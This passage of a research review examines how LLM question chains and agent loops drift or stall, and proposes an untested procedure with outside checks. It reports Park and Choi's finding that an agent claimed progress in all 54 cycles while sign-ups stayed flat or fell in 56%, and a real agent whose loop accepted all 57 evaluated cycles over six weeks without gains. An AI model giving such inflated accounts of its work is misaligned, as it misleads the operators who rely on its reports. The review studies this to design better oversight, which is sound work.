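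This likely works where the thirteen changes failed partly because the program chooses what to keep. The forceful prompts included instructions to avoid old subjects, and the memory method changed what the model read, but neither discarded a finished message for being too similar. Another likely reason is that every edit had to improve a score, and a nonsensical edit won't make a program perform better, even though strange wording can be rewarded for novelty. The research loops also had a definite task and received real results, while the conversations had neither. The two groups measured success differently, which may account for part of the contrast. Adding the same filter to Kong and colleagues' conversations would help separate these explanations.

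The first two parts would be easy to copy in a question chain. For the pickling question, the categories might be salt, timing, temperature, choice of vegetable, safety and storage. If most recent questions had been about salt, the program would favour one about storage. It would need a rule for categories that no question has covered, because 1/p is undefined for them. The cut-off of 0.85 would also need calibrating so that a question that differs from an old one only in the temperature it mentions passes the filter.

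Generating extra proposals adds little time to a research loop, since testing each edit can take five minutes. The added time is about 1.4% per step, according to He and colleagues. A question chain has no comparably long test, so writing five questions to use one would take a larger share of its time, though questions are much shorter than answers.

A chain also has no score like the one that kept the edits sensible, so a novelty filter alone could push it off its subject. The chain needs a limit on how far its prompts can move from the seed as well.

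### Going back to the seed question

A program can try to correct drift by restating the seed question in every prompt, starting again with an empty context, or writing new questions from the seed instead of from the last answer. The following experiments each tested something else, so they provide only indirect evidence about these remedies.

Restating the seed should at least stop its details from disappearing for good. Suppose a detail survives each step with probability 0.95, and the program restates the full seed every ten steps. If the model picks up the detail again after each restatement, the detail will be present in about 80% of steps on average, however long the chain runs. Restating the seed at every step adds only a few dozen tokens per step.

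Menon and colleagues' investment simulation suggested that restating the subject may not be enough to keep every model on it. Once a chain contains 50 questions about the history of salt, a one-line reminder that the subject is cucumbers may have little influence.

Starting a new context removes that history. Kong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Laban and colleagues, who found that models become less reliable when a task's details arrive over several turns, partly because early assumptions and attempted answers influence later responses. This suggests putting all the relevant details into one prompt and starting a new context with it.

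Restarting a chain also erases its record of earlier questions. Losing that kind of record made the agents in *DeLoop* much more likely to repeat themselves, and Deng and colleagues found that separate sessions often open with similar ideas. A restarted chain should therefore carry over a list of its earlier questions and a short summary of each answer.

Branching from the seed limits how far any question can be from it. If the program writes ten questions from the seed and then ten from each of the answers, it gets 110 questions, none more than two steps away. At the same survival rate of 0.95, a detail has a 90% chance of surviving two steps, but would almost certainly be lost by the end of a single chain of 110 questions. However, a program that branches this way can't follow a surprising line of thought for long.

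Branches may also repeat one another, since ten separate calls with the same seed could produce the same obvious question several times. Asking for all ten questions in one call may reduce this repetition. Based on Deng and colleagues' results, ten ideas from one session would cover about 12 categories, compared with 8.7 for the first ideas from ten sessions. The program still has to compare questions across branches, because two different answers can lead to the same follow-up.

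### Who decides whether the chain is making progress

All these remedies need a way to judge whether a step was worthwhile, and the model's own opinion is the easiest to get. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested how far that opinion can be trusted. An agent edited a website's sign-up pages to get more people to register. A simulator then calculated the number of sign-ups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear button to click, the size of the page, the number of registration steps and the amount of text. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach.

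Three judges decided which edits to keep. One accepted the agent's own report. Another was a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own past decisions, and was told to reject any edit that lacked evidence. The third used the simulator's result. Each judge had three runs of six cycles, 54 cycles in total.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 runs, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them. Relying on the agent's reports therefore meant accepting every run. In one of these runs, the first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three added customer praise and an email box, and sign-ups fell to 91 while the agent kept reporting progress.

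| Judge | Accepted edits that brought no gain | Best average sign-ups reached | Final average sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The simulator's 0% follows from the rule, since it accepted only edits that raised sign-ups. Likewise, its final result has to equal its best.

The stronger model accepted four of the ten edits that did harm and five of the eight that helped. Picking nine of the 18 edits at random would include at least five of the helpful ones about 32% of the time. With so few edits, the model's judgement can't be distinguished from guessing. Its reasons sounded sensible, but the files didn't show how users would respond.

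In a second task, the same judge could check the page directly against five written requirements, including an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge accepted every edit that met another requirement and rejected every one that didn't. The agent's own report was still wrong in half the cycles. A separate judge can therefore be useful if it has all the information the decision depends on.

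Park and Choi also tested whether the simulator helped by giving the agent better information. When they told the agent only whether the program had accepted its edit, and not the number of sign-ups, the final average was 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full results. Most of the benefit seems to have come from refusing bad edits.

This was a small pilot with a single agent model, and the size of the effect depends on the simulator's design. Park and Choi also changed their main measure. They had planned to count only accepted edits with exactly zero effect, but all three judges would then have scored 0%, because the bad edits on the first task all reduced sign-ups. Counting harmful edits is reasonable, and they disclose the change, but their main hypothesis passed only under the revised definition. The simulator also rewarded the agent for removing email verification, though this might simply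 have let in more false registrations.

The work began after an agent was observed running a real web service for six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop accepted all 57 of the cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. After the operators began to reward outside results and added a separate checker, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. This case shows that a loop can report progress for weeks without making any. It doesn't show how often this happens or what fixed the behaviour, because it covers one service, has no comparison, and the operators made both changes together. The original rule also rewarded new analyses, so the agent was partly following its instructions.

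A judge that can see the text of the seed and the earlier questions has what it needs to decide whether a new question is a repeat or has left the subject, much as in the task with written requirements. Judging whether an answer is true or helps the person who asked usually requires information from outside the transcript, which the chain has to get from a search, a calculation or a person. Outside information may not be enough by itself. In DeVilling's revision loops, one outside check made a stalled text start changing again, but DeVilling reported no gain in accuracy. The program also has to reject or undo steps that fail the check.

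### A procedure for a question chain

The following procedure combines the best-supported remedies. It hasn't been tested as a whole, and the right-hand column gives the closest test of each step.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Set a limit on rounds and another on tokens, in code that the model can't override. | Follows from how the program works. Hou and colleagues show that real projects omit such limits. |
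| 2. Put the seed question in every prompt, with a list of earlier questions and one-line answers. | Partly tested. Short records prevented immediate repeats in tool-using agents, but lists of past actions didn't help over whole runs. Evidence for restating the seed is indirect. |
| 3. Ask for several questions at once and favour aspects of the subject that the chain has neglected. | Tested in research loops by He and colleagues. |
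| 4. Drop any question too close to an earlier one, using a calibrated cut-off. | Tested in research loops, on descriptions of edits. |
| 5. Have a separate model check the remaining questions against the seed and its conditions. | Tested by Park and Choi on web pages with written requirements, in three short runs. |
| 6. If no question survives two attempts, write new ones from the seed. If those fail as well, stop. | Untested. |
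| 7. Every ten rounds, check important claims against an outside source. If one is false, return to the last question before it. | Tested in research loops with numerical scores. Untested for written answers. |
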